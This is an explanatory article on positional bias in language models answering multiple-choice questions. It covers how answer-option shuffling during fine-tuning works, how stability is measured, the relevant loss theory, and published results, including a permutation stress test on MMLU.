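# Shuffling answer options in training to stop language models relying on position

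## What is a positional shortcut, and how does a model pick one up?

A multiple-choice question comes with a list of options, one of which, called the key, is correct. Researchers use this format to test language models because a program can mark the answers, and developers also use it to train models. The prompt usually gives the question and then the options, each labelled with a letter, and the model returns one letter. Each letter stands only for the text that follows it in the prompt, so reordering the options can change which letter is correct while the question stays the same.

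A positional shortcut is a learned rule for choosing an answer by its place in the list instead of its content. A model can pick one up during fine-tuning, when a developer takes a model already trained on general text and trains it further on examples of a particular task. On each example, fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal weights to make the correct output more probable. The model can therefore learn to use anything in the prompt that helps predict the correct letter, whether or not it relates to the subject. Researchers call this shortcut learning when the model comes to depend on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. A common remedy is answer permutation, or shuffling, in which the developer shows each training question with its options in different orders and updates the correct label to match.

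Here is one question, "Which planet orbits closest to the Sun?", in two orders.

| Letter | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| A | Venus | Mars |
| B | Mercury (key) | Earth |
| C | Mars | Venus |
| D | Earth | Mercury (key) |

A model that compares the option texts answers B for the first order and D for the second. A model that has learned to pick the second option answers B both times. Its first answer is correct, so the shortcut can be detected only from the second order, where B is Earth and the answer is wrong.

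### Place, letter and order sensitivity

A model that answers B in both orders might be following the second position or the letter B. We can't tell which from the example, because B comes second both times. Label bias is a preference for an option's symbol, regardless of the text attached to it. Most multiple-choice prompts keep each letter in the same position, as in a case described by *PageRecall* (2026). A system that answered questions from research papers scored 84% on 50 questions, which looked unremarkable, but it had chosen A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D, the last option, 22 times. The developers then asked each question three times, moving the answer texts between the letters, and took a majority vote. This raised accuracy on their development questions from 85.4% to 90.2%, a gain that came from two changed answers. The vote reduces the effect of either preference, but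 it can't show which one caused the excess of D answers, because D stayed last throughout.

Researchers need a prompt with labels in an unusual order to separate the effect of an option's position from that of its letter. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports such a test with long lists of candidates. The models' choices clustered near the front of the list even when the researchers numbered the candidates in reverse, so position mattered more than the number. That result may not carry over to four lettered options. *ABCD All Biases Come Disguised* (2026) tested those with synthetic nonsense questions that models could not answer from knowledge. Some models relied on position, some on the label, some on the distribution of correct answers among the worked examples in the prompt, and some on a combination of these.

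Order sensitivity is how much a model's answer changes when the same options appear in a different order. It can vary a lot between questions, even if the model's preference for a position is constant. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model scores each option on its content and adds 0.5 to whichever comes first. The order then affects the answer only when the best option leads by less than 0.5 on content. If Mercury leads Venus by 2 points, the model picks Mercury in any order. If Canberra leads Sydney by only 0.3 on another question, the model picks Sydney whenever Sydney comes first.

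The bonus may also differ between questions, favouring the first place on some and the last on others. Over a whole test these effects can cancel out, so the model shows no overall preference for any place even though many of its answers depend on the order. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) states formally that having no positional bias is necessary but not sufficient for a model's answers to stay the same whatever the order.

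### Measuring instability

Four options can be ordered in 24 ways and ten in more than 3.6 million, so studies usually test a sample of orders. They often use cyclic shifts, the K orders made by rotating a list of K options, which put each option in each position once. The measures below follow the definitions in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026).

- Average accuracy is accuracy averaged over the option orders tested.
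- Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly under every order tested. It is the score that would remain if an adversary chose the order of each question.
- The accuracy drop is average accuracy minus worst-case accuracy.
- The flip rate is how often the chosen option changes with the order. Liu and colleagues count it per pair of orders, while other studies count the questions whose answer changes at least once.

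What has to stay the same is the chosen text. In the planet example the letter ought to change from B to D. A made-up test of three questions in four orders shows how the measures behave:

| Question and key | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet closest to the Sun (Mercury) | Mercury | Mercury | Mercury | Mercury |
| Metal with the symbol Fe (iron) | iron | iron | iron | lead |
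| Capital of Australia (Canberra) | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney | Melbourne |

The model gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 correct answers out of 12, an average accuracy of 66.7%. It answers only the planet question correctly in all four orders, so its worst-case accuracy is 33.3% and the accuracy drop is 33.3 points. It changes its answer at least once on two of the three questions, so the flip rate per question is 66.7%.

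Each question's four orders form six pairs. The planet question has no pair with different answers. The metal question has three, because "lead" differs from each of the three "iron" answers. The capital question has five, because only the two "Sydney" answers agree. The flip rate per pair is the mean of 0/6, 3/6 and 5/6, or 44.4%.

Now take a second model that answers Mercury, iron and Sydney under every order. It too gets 8 answers out of 12 right.

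| Measure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy drop | 33.3 points | 0 points |
| Flip rate per question | 66.7% | 0% |
| Flip rate per pair | 44.4% | 0% |

These models have the same average accuracy. The second has order invariance, meaning it gives the same answer under every order of the options, but it is consistently wrong about Australia. A training method can improve a model's stability without improving its knowledge, or the reverse.

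The number of orders tested matters when comparing studies because, as *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) points out, testing more orders can only add to the questions that flip. In its own audit, three orders exposed most, though not all, of the unstable answers that six did. Extra orders can likewise only lower worst-case accuracy, since each is another chance to fail. Estimates from a handful of orders therefore make a model look more stable than it is. Even on such estimates, Liu and colleagues found that all ten decision models they tested lost accuracy in the worst case. These models return probabilities over a given list of options in one pass, without writing text.

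Many studies report only how evenly a model's choices fall on the letters, and a short calculation shows what such a figure leaves out. Let f be the share of questions that flip, and suppose every option appears equally often in every place. On a question that never flips, the chosen text visits each of the K places equally often, so each letter receives exactly 1/K of the choices. Write q for the share of choices that a given letter receives on the questions that do flip. Its share over the whole test is then

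p = (1 − f)/K + f·q, and so p − 1/K = f·(q − 1/K).

The unevenness in the whole test equals the flip rate f times the unevenness among the flipping questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) states this result for the spread of letter choices. If the flipping questions lean toward different letters and q is near 1/K for every letter, the overall unevenness is close to zero however large f is.

A model's answers can depend on the order of the options even when it shows no clear preference for a letter, so a check for a favourite letter can miss the problem. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, gave four models 1,140 questions from MMLU with the options in every cyclic shift. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 84.5% correctly, and its accuracy hardly varied with the position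 of the correct answer (a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points across positions). Yet on 22.5% of the questions, it chose a different option in at least one shift.

### Where the shortcut comes from

The simplest source of a positional shortcut is a training set whose correct answers are unevenly spread over the positions. If 40% of the correct answers are at B and 20% are at each of the other three letters, a model that always answers B scores 40% without reading the questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Training pushes the model towards this rule even if the model never fully adopts it. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct letter. On questions the model cannot answer, its average loss is 1.386 if it spreads its probability evenly and 1.332 if it matches the skew. The reduction is small, but it applies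 across all the questions the model cannot answer and requires no knowledge of the subject.

Wang (2024), in *Investigating Fine-Tuning of Language Models for Multiple-Choice Questions*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied which properties of the training data affect positional bias. Wang fine-tuned models with low-rank adaptation, which saves computation by training small additions to the weight matrices. Balancing or enlarging the fine-tuning data raised accuracy on multiple-choice test sets, and performance was best when the training data had the same qualities and distributions as the test data. This means that if training and test questions share a skew towards B, a model that has learned the skew benefits from it, and its accuracy score hides the problem. Testing with balanced keys, or with each question's options in several orders, exposes it. To avoid such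 a skew, Liu and colleagues rebalanced their data before training so that the keys fell evenly on all positions.

Developers can easily skew an answer key by accident, especially if they have a language model write their training questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing multiple-choice questions place the correct answer unevenly across positions, with strong imbalances in some of the larger models. Versions trained for reasoning were somewhat less uneven. Converting other kinds of data into multiple-choice questions can also skew the key. In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of questions with several correct options, partly from documents that already had topic labels. Some topics recur very often, so if each topic always had the same letter, the letters for common topics would be good guesses. Xu and colleagues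 therefore reassigned the letters for each question.

Balanced keys do not remove every clue, because the order of the options can also be informative. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues, 2024) found that more than 95% of MMLU lists its options in a logical order, such as numbers from smallest to largest. Options like "all of the above" also have a usual place. In Hanna and Feng's sample, an option of this type was the correct answer to 41 questions, and it was at D in 37 of them. A model always trained on such lists can learn where each kind of option usually goes. It can also memorize the correct letter for a particular question, since that letter never changes.

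Xu and colleagues reordered the options of SATA-BENCH once and tested three models again. The share of questions on which Claude 3 Haiku chose exactly the right set of options fell by 24 points, from about 36%. Its Jaccard index, the number of options in both the chosen and the correct set divided by the number in either, fell by 35 points. They conclude that the scores fell because models pick up positional rules from training data in which the order of options never changes.

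The drops are large, but they are weak evidence for that explanation. According to the same paper, the builders had already shuffled the options while making the benchmark. One random order is on average no harder than another, so a second shuffle should leave a model's score about the same, even if many individual answers change. The results also differ widely between models. Precision, the share of chosen options that are correct, fell by 34.7 points for Claude 3 Haiku and by 3.9 for Llama 3.1 405B. Something other than a general habit from training may have contributed, perhaps the way the reordered labels were handled. Xu and colleagues propose fine-tuning on randomly ordered options as the next experiment.

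Another source is the step from an answer's text to its letter. A model may identify Mercury as the answer and still fail to return the letter next to it. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) named the ability to link an option to its letter "symbol binding". Their example is a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave the highest probability to A, which stood for pizza. When the list was reversed, it again gave the highest probability to A, which now stood for French beans.

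Robinson and colleagues measured symbol binding on 100 science questions with four options each. They presented every question in all 24 orders, took the share of orders that produced the most frequent answer, and averaged these shares across questions. GPT-2 scored close to 25%, the baseline for random choice. Codex and the largest InstructGPT, descendants of GPT-3 trained further on code and on following instructions, respectively, were far more consistent, while GPT-3 scored about half as high as they did. Poor binding also keeps a model from using what it knows. On the full set of 500 science questions, GPT-3 got 57.4% right when it scored the text of each option separately, but 41.4% when it had to pick a letter. Codex did better when picking a letter, at 83.0% against 65.6%.

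When a model only weakly links each letter to its option's text, its answer depends mostly on the letter itself and its position. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that this bias persists through supervised fine-tuning, and they trace it mainly to inadequate symbol binding.

Positional shortcuts are possible because of how the network is designed. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, needs information about the position of each word, or it could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". In most language models, each word also draws only on the words before it, so the network uses options A, B and C when it computes its representation of option D, but none of the other options when it computes that of A. The same text therefore produces different internal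 values in different places, even before any fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao studied an extreme case, the GPT-2 family, which consistently favours A, and located modules inside the network that are responsible. Fine-tuning therefore starts from a model that already represents position and may already rely on it. Skewed or fixed option lists in the training data can strengthen that tendency, while balanced lists do not reinforce it.

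### How strong the effect is in tested models

An older study of MMLU by Gupta and colleagues is still often cited. They took ten open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and shuffled the answer options of the whole benchmark twice. For each shuffle, they counted a question as correct only if the model answered both the original and the shuffled version correctly, then averaged the two scores. Llama 3 70B Instruct fell from an ordinary accuracy of 80.3% to 75.3% on this stricter score, and Gemma 7B Instruct fell from 51.7% to 38.0%. On problem-solving subjects such as high school mathematics, Gemma fell from 38.9% to 22.2%.

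The score counts a question only if the model answers both versions correctly, so it can never exceed accuracy on the original version, and a fall in all ten models was close to certain. The falls measure instability, not whether the shuffled test was harder. After a shuffle, Llama missed about 6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and Gemma missed more than a quarter.

For newer models, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran the largest of the recent tests. They moved the key of every MMLU question to A, measured accuracy, and repeated this for B, C and D. The gap between the best and the worst position, in percentage points, depended heavily on how they put the question:

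| Model | Direct answer | Direct, with five examples | Step by step | Step by step, with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. The smallest model stands out with a gap of 56.9 points, which shows how strongly a few worked examples in the prompt can bias a weak model towards one letter. For direct answers, the trend is hard to see above 8 billion parameters, since Qwen3-235B has a wider gap than Qwen3-8B. The gap also varies with language. With step-by-step prompts, it was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese for GPT-5.2, and 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic for Qwen3-32B.

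Li and colleagues also tested models in a thinking mode, in which the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In this mode, DeepSeek-V3.2 was almost equally accurate in all positions, and they call thinking models "nearly immune" to position bias.

*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The study compares questions that led to short and long reasoning within each of thirteen combinations of model and reasoning mode. In twelve of them, longer reasoning was associated with more position bias after controlling for accuracy (correlations of 0.11 to 0.41). Hard questions could explain this correlation by producing both long reasoning and unstable answers, so the researchers also cut the reasoning off at different points and let the model continue from there. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the share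 of continuations that moved to an option in a favoured position rose from 16% at early cuts to 32% at late ones.

Both studies find little position bias in the largest models, but they explain it differently. In *More Thinking, More Bias*, DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, had a bias score of only 0.019 overall but 0.071 on the quarter of questions with the longest reasoning. The paper's interpretation is that high accuracy hides the bias without removing its cause. Li and colleagues attribute the low bias to the reasoning itself.

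Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, gives some support to the first interpretation. Tamba tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on questions from five MMLU subjects, using every possible order of the answer options, for a total of 24,000 calls. Position bias was statistically detectable only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, models make too few errors to reveal a pattern, and Tamba argues that a clean result for a frontier model on MMLU means "not measurable, not unbiased". Li and colleagues used the full benchmark and could detect smaller gaps, but they also looked at accuracy by position. Hanna and Feng's experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 shows that this measure can miss a lot even at 84.5% accuracy, well inside Tamba's range.

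The evidence on smaller models is also mixed. Step-by-step prompts cut the gap for Qwen3-1.7B from 15.3 to 5.1 points. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on economic choices, and the same kind of prompt increased the estimated position bias in three and reversed its direction in the fourth. Hanna and Feng found that reasoning lowered the flip rate of GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU from 20.3% to 13.1% of questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, it made accuracy much more even across positions of the correct answer, but the flip rate barely changed (53.3% against 54.7%). Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the use of different measures, since reasoning can remove a model's preference for one position while leaving its individual answers just as unstable.

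A model fine-tuned to return only a letter writes no reasoning that could help or harm its answer. *More Thinking, More Bias* treats the bias in direct answers as a separate phenomenon, unrelated to how long a model reasons when prompted to. It found this bias to be strong in the Llama model it tested and weak in the Qwen model. This is the bias that shuffled training has to address in a model that returns only a letter.

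## How are answers shuffled in training, and why should it work?

Answer permutation changes only the training data, leaving the network and the loss function as they were. It shuffles the options so that an option's position no longer helps to predict the correct letter.

### The procedure

Take the planet question again, with the options Venus, Mercury (the key), Mars and Earth in that order. One training step goes as follows.

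1. Draw an order π, a rearrangement of the numbers 1 to K. Suppose the draw is (3, 4, 1, 2), which puts the third original option first, the fourth second, and so on.
2. Rewrite the list. It now reads A Mars, B Earth, C Venus, D Mercury. The letters stay in their usual places and only the texts move.
3. Remap the label. The key was option 2, and the number 2 stands in the fourth place of π, so the correct letter changes from B to D.
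4. Remap the letters in any explanation that comes with the answer.
5. Compute the loss on the new letter and adjust the weights.

Skipping the third step would make 75% of the labels wrong, because a random order of four options leaves the correct answer in its original position only a quarter of the time. The fourth step is easier to get wrong. An explanation such as "B, because Mercury is closer than Venus (A)" has to become "D, because Mercury is closer than Venus (C)". The program must replace all the letters at once. If it changes every A to C and later every C to A, the original A's end up as A again. Explanations that name the option's text instead of its letter avoid this problem.

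The same mapping, run backwards, turns the letter a model returns into the option it stands for. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use this to check whether two answers given under different option orders pick the same text. They need this check because they train by reinforcement learning, where a program rewards the model's own answers.

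The loss should cover only the answer. In *QMOS*, Guda, Ashungafac and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, on 1,461 questions about telecommunications standards. When they trained it to predict the words of the prompt as well as the answer, the loss on held-out questions kept falling but accuracy did not improve. They suspected that the model was only getting better at predicting the questions. When they gave the prompt's words zero weight in the loss, accuracy rose as the loss fell, though they say their explanation needs more experiments.

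Shuffling adds a reason to leave the prompt out of the loss. No model can predict a random order, so including the option list adds an irreducible ln 24 = 3.18 nats per four-option question, which have nothing to do with answering it. (A nat is the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms.) This is more than twice the 1.386-nat loss from guessing the answer letter at random.

### What shuffling does to the loss

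A two-option example shows why the method should work. Suppose the key comes first in 80% of the training questions, and a model that knows nothing about the subject gives the first option a probability q. Its average loss is

−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q).

With q = 0.5 the loss is 0.693 nats. It reaches its minimum of 0.500 at q = 0.8, where the model matches the skew. The model can therefore lower its loss by 0.193 nats per question using position alone.

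After shuffling, half of the keys that came first stay there and half of those that came second move up, so 40% + 10% = 50% of keys now come first. The loss becomes −0.5 ln q − 0.5 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.5.

| Probability given to the first option | Loss before shuffling | Loss after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.916 |

With shuffled answers, the model can no longer lower its loss by using position, and keeping the old preference adds 0.223 nats to the loss. Fine-tuning on shuffled questions can therefore weaken an existing preference as well as prevent a new one. To get its loss below 0.693 nats, the model has to use the texts.

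A model trained on shuffled options may still choose between them for the wrong reasons. If the correct answer tends to be the longest option, it remains the longest in every order, so shuffling doesn't remove that cue.

### Four versions and what they cost

Developers can shuffle answer options in at least four ways. The table compares them for lists of four and ten options, with the amount of training measured in passes through the original data.

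| Version | Cost, K = 4 | Cost, K = 10 | Places the key visits per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the key positions once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fresh random order each epoch, for four epochs | 4 | 4 | on average 2.7 of 4, or 3.4 of 10 |
| Cyclic shifts | 4 | 10 | all |
| All K! orders | 24 | 3,628,800 | all |

Balancing once means moving options until the correct answers are spread evenly across all positions, as Liu and colleagues did with their 891,107 training examples. This requires no extra training and removes the whole gain in the two-option example. But it can leave a pattern in the data. If the correct answer always comes first in chemistry questions and second in history questions, a set with equal numbers of each is balanced, yet a model can still predict the position from the subject. Drawing a random order for each question breaks that link. Even then, each question keeps one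 correct letter, which a model can memorize if it sees the question repeatedly.

Reshuffling the options in every epoch, or pass through the training data, changes that letter too. Guda and colleagues did this at the end of each epoch, without trying to select particular orders. If the developer was already going to train for several epochs, the shuffling adds almost no compute. If not, Liu and colleagues point out, it multiplies the training compute by the number of epochs. Extra epochs also change a model in ways unrelated to order, so a study needs a fixed-order control, a model trained on the same questions for just as long without reshuffling.

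Random draws do not cover the positions evenly for each question. Over four epochs, the correct answer to a four-option question has only a 4!/4⁴, or 9.4%, chance of appearing in all four positions. This unevenness hardly matters for a general preference for one position, because the draws even out over thousands of questions, but it matters more for what the model can learn about a single question.

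Cyclic shifts put each option in every position equally often. With four options, they take as much training as four epochs of random orders, and with ten options, as much as ten. Using all K! orders of K options is feasible only for short lists. If all 1,461 telecommunications questions had five options, using all 120 orders of each would produce 175,320 examples. A thousand questions with ten options would produce 3.6 billion.

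### Why cyclic shifts keep neighbours together

Rotating a list moves every option by the same number of places, so neighbouring options stay together except where the list wraps round. In the four shifts ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, B comes directly after A three times out of four. In random orders, this happens on average one time in four. With ten options, it happens nine times in ten for shifts and one time in ten for random orders.

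A model can exploit this. Suppose a question writer habitually puts the most tempting wrong answer just before the key, as with Venus and Mercury in the planet question. The rule "choose the option after the most tempting one" then gives the right answer in three of the four shifts, even though the key appears in each position equally often. With random orders, the rule does no better than guessing.

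Zheng and colleagues therefore train on five orders of each four-option question, the four shifts plus the reversed list DCBA. In their tests with Llama 3.1 8B, five orders worked better than the four shifts alone. Using all 24 orders raised one score on TinyMMLU, a small sample of MMLU, from 75% to 77%, but took nearly five times the compute. This score is the share of questions for which the model's most frequent answer over all 24 orders is correct. The reversed list makes the coverage slightly uneven. If 40% of the original keys are at B and 20% at each other letter, the five orders put 28% of keys at C and 24% at each other letter. Balancing the keys beforehand removes this imbalance.

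Keeping the same options next to each other may also make it less effective to average a model's answers over several orders when it is in use. On questions with ten options, Liu and colleagues found that averaging over ten cyclic shifts left an accuracy drop of 8.7 points, compared with 7.8 for only eight random orders. They suspect this is because cyclic shifts keep the options in the same relative order. A developer who wants each option to appear equally often in each position, without fixed neighbours, can draw a new random starting order for each question before rotating it.

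### The objective as an average over orders

Write x for a question, g for its key, and p(g | x, π) for the probability that the model gives to the key when the options stand in order π. Shuffled training minimises

L = average over questions of [ (1/K!) · Σ −ln p(g | x, π) ],

where the sum runs over all K! orders. No developer has to compute that sum. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, show that if each training step applies one random transformation to each example, the resulting gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the weights) is on average equal to the gradient of the full sum. One random order per epoch is thus a noisy way of minimising the loss over all 24 orders, or all 3.6 million. Plain cyclic shifts minimise a different average, over K orders only.

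Chen and colleagues also split the variance of any quantity measured on the examples, such as the loss, into a part due to differences between questions and a part due to the order of each question's options. Averaging over orders removes the second part, so a training set of a given size yields a more reliable estimate of the true loss. Drawing a single order at each step brings some of that noise back. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) note in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* that this may offset the gain, and that the net effect on training is unclear.

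The objective also favours models that ignore the order, and the argument is short. Take any model and define a second predictor that averages its probabilities over all orders:

p̄(g | x) = (1/K!) · Σ p(g | x, π).

This predictor gives the same answer under every order by construction. The function −ln is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, and for such functions Jensen's inequality states that the value at an average is never more than the average of the values. Hence

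−ln p̄(g | x) ≤ (1/K!) · Σ −ln p(g | x, π).

The left side is the averaged predictor's loss on the question, and the right side is the original model's expected loss when the order is random. The two are equal only if the model gives the key the same probability in every order. The inequality still holds after averaging over the questions, so the averaged predictor's expected cross-entropy (the loss used here) is never higher than the model's. Chen et al. and Lyle et al. prove general versions of this result.

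For example, suppose a model must choose between Mercury and Venus, and Mercury is correct. If the model gives Mercury a probability of 0.6 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, its expected loss is (0.511 + 2.303)/2 = 1.407. The averaged probability is 0.35, with a loss of 1.050. The inequality holds for cross-entropy but not for accuracy, since the original model is right in one of the two orders while the averaged predictor always chooses Venus. It also applies only to expected losses over random orders. If Mercury always came first, the original model's loss would be 0.511, which is lower than the averaged predictor's.

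### Why the result is only approximately order-invariant

If training could find the best of all possible functions on unlimited data, Jensen's inequality implies that this function would not be sensitive to option order. But actual training adjusts the weights of one network on a finite set of questions. The averaged predictor runs that network K! times, once per ordering, and there may be no weights that reproduce the average in a single pass.

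Lyle and colleagues stress that training on transformed data minimises an averaged loss and does not search for an invariant function. They prove that the two are equivalent for linear models with a strictly convex loss. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks, which are not linear. They also trained small networks on images of handwritten digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. The networks' predictions for digits soon varied little with rotation, while their predictions for pictures of clothing, which they had not trained on, varied more and more with rotation as training went on. Rotated images differ greatly from reordered options, but the result shows that a network can learn an invariance for one kind of input without learning it in general.

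The loss also corrects position bias more weakly as training succeeds. The simplified model described earlier adds 0.5 to the score of whichever option comes first. If it converts the scores of two options into probabilities in the standard way, this bonus raises the expected loss by 0.031 nats when the options are otherwise tied, but by only 0.0008 nats, about 36 times less, when the correct option leads by 5 points. Once the model answers its training questions confidently, for whatever reason, the loss barely pushes the bonus towards zero. The bonus can then still decide the answer to new questions where the options have nearly equal scores.

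The usual shuffling also keeps each letter in the same place, with A always first. After training on such lists, the Llama 3.1 8B model of Zheng and colleagues answered 89.3% of the ARC-Challenge science questions correctly, averaged over all 24 orders. Accuracy was 80.7% when they rotated the letters and left the texts in place. The drop may reflect a limit in what the model learned, or lists with letters out of sequence may be harder to read. Running the same test on a model without this training would help to tell which, but the paper reports that comparison only for normal lettering.

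In their results on variance, Chen and colleagues assume that a reordered example is as likely to occur as the original, which is not true of every test. If a test always lists numerical options from smallest to largest, for example, random shuffling trains the model mostly on orders that the test never uses. When the assumption holds only approximately, Chen and colleagues find that averaging still reduces variance but introduces a bias, which depends on how far the transformed data differ from the original data. Shuffling can therefore lower accuracy on conventionally ordered tests even when it makes answers more stable.

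### Questions that a developer cannot shuffle safely

Options that refer to other options by letter can change meaning when the list is shuffled. Take the question "Which of these are noble gases?" with the options A neon, B oxygen, C argon and D "both A and C", where D is correct. If the list is reversed, "both A and C" becomes option A, so it now refers to itself and to oxygen, which is not a noble gas, and leaves out both neon and argon. The remapped label still treats it as correct, so training teaches the model a wrong answer.

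| Kind of option | What goes wrong | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|
| "Both B and D" | The letters point to other texts | Remap the letters, name the texts instead, or keep the original order |
| "All of the above", "none of the above" | "Above" covers only the options listed earlier | Keep it last and shuffle the rest, or reword it as "all of these options" |
| Numbers or dates in order | The key stays correct, but the list looks unusual | Shuffle for stability under any order, and include some sorted lists if the test will have them |

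Rewording "all of the above" is better than pinning it to the end, because a pinned option keeps its letter and a model can still learn to associate the two. Neither remedy helps if "all of the above" is the correct answer too often, because the model can recognise the phrase in any position. A search for single letters and for words like "above" and "both" will find most of these questions, and someone should check the matches by hand.

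Published datasets already contain answer options that make no sense in their listed position. Robinson and colleagues give an example from Cosmos QA, a reading comprehension dataset, in which "None of the above choices" is option A.

The same paper has the best-known evidence on how much such items matter. Robinson and colleagues tested Codex using prompts with worked examples, and compared its accuracy on the original order with its accuracy under a "strong shuffle", which always moves the correct answer to a different letter.

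| Dataset | Original order | Strong shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic exam questions) | 47.3% | 41.6% |
| MedMCQA (medical exam questions) | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Winogrande XL (which of two names fits a gap) | 72.1% | 66.7% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| Cosmos QA | 82.4% | 83.7% |

They say a slight drop is expected when options refer to their order, as in "both B and D are correct". That is plausible for the two exam datasets, but it can't explain the drop on Winogrande, whose options are just two words or names, such as "Leslie" and "Nelson". Something else must have lowered Codex's score there by 5.4 points, perhaps that the names no longer appeared in the same order as in the sentence. Part of the drops on LogiQA and MedMCQA may have a similar cause, so they don't measure how many questions shuffling breaks. Counting the affected options in each dataset would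 measure that.

### Can a transformer undo a shuffle?

If a model sorted the answer options alphabetically inside the network and then answered from the sorted list, it would give the same answer whatever order it received them in. In *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) prove that a simplified version of the usual language-model design cannot do this sorting.

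The original list is a matrix Y with one row per item, and the reordering is a matrix P of zeros and ones with a single one in each row and column. The shuffled list is PY. The network has to recover Y from P and PY, so it does not have to work out how the list was shuffled. The theorem states that for any number of layers, any weights and any P that changes the order, there is some list Y that does not appear anywhere in the network's internal values.

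The proof uses the causal mask, which prevents each position from using information from later ones. Any reordering moves at least one item to an earlier position. If the shuffled list begins with Mars and Earth, and the sorted list should begin with Earth, the network has to place Earth in the first position without access to the second, where Earth appears. Adding layers does not help, because the mask applies in every layer. Starting the sorted copy at a later position does not help either, because the input ends with the list and too few positions remain to hold the whole copy.

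The setting is much simpler than a working language model. Each item is a single row, a separate marker identifies each position, and the network has attention layers, which move information between positions, but none of the layers that transform each position separately. Alur and colleagues also prove that either of two small changes makes the task possible. Two layers are enough if the causal mask is removed, or if the mask is kept and blank "scratch" positions, one per item, follow the list. They trained networks with and without the mask on lists of ten items. The masked network ended with a mean squared error of about 2.5, no better than random guessing, while the unmasked one reached 0.00015.

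The theorem means that no amount of shuffled training data, however good, can teach such a network to sort the options in place, because no setting of its weights can express that operation.

But a model doesn't need to sort its options to choose the same one whatever their order. Alur and colleagues present sorting only as a sufficient route to order invariance. A language model answers at the end of the prompt, where the mask hides none of the options. It can score each option against the question and return the letter of the best, just as you can find the tallest person in a row without lining everyone up by height. The end of the prompt, and any reasoning the model writes there, may also serve as scratch space. Alur and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why writing out intermediate steps helps models.

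The theorem therefore does not show that shuffled training must fail. The two constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training on real questions will find them.

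## How much stability and accuracy has shuffling added?

Two experiments trained the same model with and without shuffling answer options. The earlier one found a very large gain from shuffling, but some of it may come from longer training. The later one, from November 2026, kept the amount of training equal and found a much smaller gain.

### The permutation attack on Llama 2

Zong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, measured how far they could lower a model's score by reordering the options. Their "permutation attack" tries every order, 24 for a four-option question, until the model answers wrongly, so a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta, fell from 40.9% to 6.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 64.8% to 40.4%.

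The 25% chance level that Zong and colleagues use for four options is a misleading baseline, though they stress that many of these scores fall below it. A model that guesses afresh in each order will almost never be right in all 24, and one that always picks A will score zero. A model would score 25% by guessing only if it chose one option's text and picked it in every order. The scores show severe instability, but not that the models do worse than random guessing.

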